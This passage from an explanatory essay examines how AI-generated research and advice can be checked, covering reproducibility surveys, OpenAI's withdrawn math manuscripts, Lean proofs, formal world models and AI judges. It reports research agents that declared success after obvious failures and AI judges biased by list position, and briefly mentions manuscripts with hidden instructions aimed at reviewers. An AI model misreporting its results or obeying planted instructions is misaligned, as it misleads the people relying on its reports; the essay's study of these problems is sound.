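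The order of the middle tiers is debatable. Lotz and Wenzel cite research on current language models with web search in which roughly a quarter to a half of citations named a real, relevant source that didn't support the specific claim. Someone who understands the subject usually has to read the source to notice this. Tracing claims to sources (tier 4) therefore often depends on expert judgement (tier 6), and is no more reliable than the reader.

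The survey also examines what outsiders can check in 24 research systems. Twenty (83%) release their code, and sixteen disclose how they selected the results they report. Only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only nine report a method for checking that a result is new.

Nine of the 24 systems use their results to choose the next step. In seven, an internal score or benchmark guides that choice. For an eighth, Ding and colleagues found only the developers' claim that such a loop exists. The ninth is CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 in which physical measurements decide the next experiment. It predates agents built on language models. ChatBattery, a newer system, also includes a laboratory test, but only for the final candidate, so the test can't correct the search.

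These counts are rough. One person coded all the systems from the full papers. A second person coded ten of them, and the two agreed 90% of the time on released materials, but only 60% on novelty checks and 50% on levels of autonomy. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which explains some of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code runs. The figures are good evidence that code is easier to obtain than the records needed to reproduce a result, but weaker evidence about how many systems check for novelty.

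### New materials and new theorems

Results can still be disputed after a physical check, as happened with A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists questioned whether the analysis had identified the products correctly. Ding and colleagues take the case as a sign that success in such a laboratory depends on trustworthy measurement.

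The laboratory's software identified each powder from the pattern it produced when X-rays passed through it. A predicted compound may have two metals in fixed, alternating positions, while a known compound has the same metals mixed at random. Their X-ray patterns can be so similar that the software mistakes the known compound for the new one. The pattern is a real measurement that a persuasive explanation can't change, but the claim of a new material also depends on how someone interprets the pattern.

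Mathematics has the strongest checker of any field, yet a recent release of AI-written proofs raised similar problems. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

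Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on the same faulty construction (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI revised fourteen more. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error if someone had formalised the faulty step.

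Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the unformalised results, because the share of wrong answers among those that pass a check depends on how often the model is wrong before any checking.

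News reports disagree about whether anyone independent has confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the withdrawals.

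A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper released with it is correct. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians still have to check the one in the paper.

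A proof assistant can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal check in Lean. Another number theorist might have chosen a different seven, and no proof assistant could settle that disagreement, because both mathematicians would accept the same theorems as true.

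### When the original authors judge the work

Researchers can check some AI-written papers by asking people who have already studied the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question but not the paper itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model, computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

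The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its language-model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

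Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and newer models might do better. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but consider the papers clearly poor, and they have released the reviews so that others can judge.

Ordinary peer review would have hidden the authorship but added more noise. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

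In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported all four of their attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper. Three failed. A conference for AI-written papers accepted the fourth after three language models and one person reviewed it. Human editors had already toned down its optimistic claims. The agents had sometimes declared success after obvious failures. Someone who read only the accepted paper would not have known about the other three projects.

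None of these reviewers could check whether a paper would still matter in ten years. The original authors know their question best, but they also judged their paper's importance before anyone else had used the results.

### Proofs about a model of the world

One reply to the argument is that a missing specification can be built. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within the specification if the mathematical model is right. The proof can also set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

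Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things such as patients and nurses. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, someone would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its starting state, and nobody has either. Even with a valid proof about a machine, an inspector would have to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

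The strongest version of the proposal avoids much of this by narrowing what must be proved. For example, a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens doesn't require a model of the body. The world model can also be deliberately pessimistic, so that the guarantee holds under many conditions.

The kidney alert could benefit from such a proof. Suppose the software can send at most 12 alerts per shift, each takes a nurse no more than ten minutes, and four nurses are always on duty solely to respond to alerts. An alert can have at most 11 others ahead of it, but keeping all four nurses busy for more than 20 minutes would take at least 12, three for each nurse. So a nurse will start on every alert within 20 minutes, whenever the alerts arrive.

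A programmer can prove the limit of 12 alerts because it is a fact about the software. The other two assumptions are about the ward. If two of the nurses are helping with a cardiac arrest, the longest possible wait rises to 50 minutes, and the theorem, though still true, no longer applies to the ward. The hospital can find out how often this happens only by observing its nurses.

Formal world models therefore extend proof to claims about places and people, but someone has to test the models against observations and specify what counts as acceptable. For the decision to adopt the alert, the specification would have to state how many falls are as bad as one case of dialysis.

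### Splitting the task and validating the tools

A task with no single check may still consist of parts that can each be checked. For the kidney report, programmers could test the code, statisticians could score the predictions, trial specialists could assess the evidence of benefit, and accountants could check the budget. Formal proofs are reliable for much the same reason, since the kernel checks one small step at a time.

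Small error rates add up when a conclusion depends on every claim being right. If a report depends on 20 claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82%, assuming their errors are independent. Checking each claim is still much better than accepting the report unread, and it helps reviewers find where to look.

The kernel also checks that the steps together imply the theorem, but no equivalent check exists for advice. Suppose the trial was run on wards with one nurse for every four patients, and the budget assumes one for every eight. The trial specialists and the accountants could both approve their parts of the report, but unless someone read the parts together and noticed the difference, the hospital might not see the benefit it is paying for.

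Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer-care system, built by Ferber and colleagues, that makes this reading easier. Its agent calls separate models to analyse tissue and scans, searches databases, and cites a source for each step of its answer. Doctors can check how the steps fit together without reconstructing the agent's reasoning, but a person still has to judge whether the agent combined the results correctly.

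Validating a tool once, as laboratories do with their analysers, saves even more work. This could also work for an agent if its assignments were similar enough. A tester could take a random sample of the agent's reports on hospital software, have specialists judge them, and estimate how often the agent is right.

That estimate would apply only to similar reports from the same version of the agent. If the developer changes the underlying model, or a hospital asks about closing a ward instead of buying software, the old result is weaker evidence. Validating the agent would save specialists from judging every report, but they would still need a way to recognise a good recommendation.

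### Rubrics and AI judges

When no better check exists, experts can judge an answer more consistently by using a rubric, a list of criteria agreed before anyone sees the answer. For the kidney report, the criteria might include whether the agent counted nursing time, compared the alert with other uses of the money, and stated how uncertain the benefit is. If several experts apply the rubric separately, their disagreements show which criteria are vague.

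A rubric is good at exposing omissions, but a report can meet every criterion and still recommend the wrong thing. For example, a report can satisfy "compared the alert with other uses of the money" without identifying the best use. An agent that sees the rubric can also write a paragraph for each criterion without improving its analysis.

Experts can also agree about an idea and be wrong about how it will turn out. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Si and colleagues in which experts compared research ideas without knowing who had written them. The experts rated an AI agent's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When the researchers later had people carry out both sets of ideas, the highly rated ideas did worse than their scores had suggested.

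AI judges can apply a rubric to thousands of reports for little money. They can also be useful critics. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers went through dozens of rounds of revision without ever recommending that the agent's papers be accepted, and they raised many of the problems that the original authors later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

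Approval from an AI judge is less reliable. Two language models re-marked Rao and colleagues' hardest group of solutions. Even if all their rejections were correct, one model missed about half of the faulty solutions and the other missed almost three-quarters. Access to the right evidence can help a lot: Luo and colleagues' judge found planted leakage far more reliably once it had the code and logs.

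More judges help only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues cite a large audit that found AI judges can give very consistent verdicts while favouring answers because of their position in a list. They also describe judges that prefer text resembling their own, and manuscripts that contain hidden instructions to the reviewer.

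A hospital could test its own judges, human or AI, by planting errors in some reports. If a panel finds 15 of 20 planted errors, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 89%. This test would expose a panel that approves everything, which a record of approvals alone would not.

The test works only for errors that someone can plant. A tester can change a unit, invent a citation or reverse the result of a trial, because the right answer is known. To plant a wrong exchange rate between dialysis and falls, the tester would first have to decide what the right one is. The panel's 75% is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges that part of the report. The hospital can require the agent to state the rate it used and show how the recommendation changes at other rates, but the hospital's managers still have to choose a rate.
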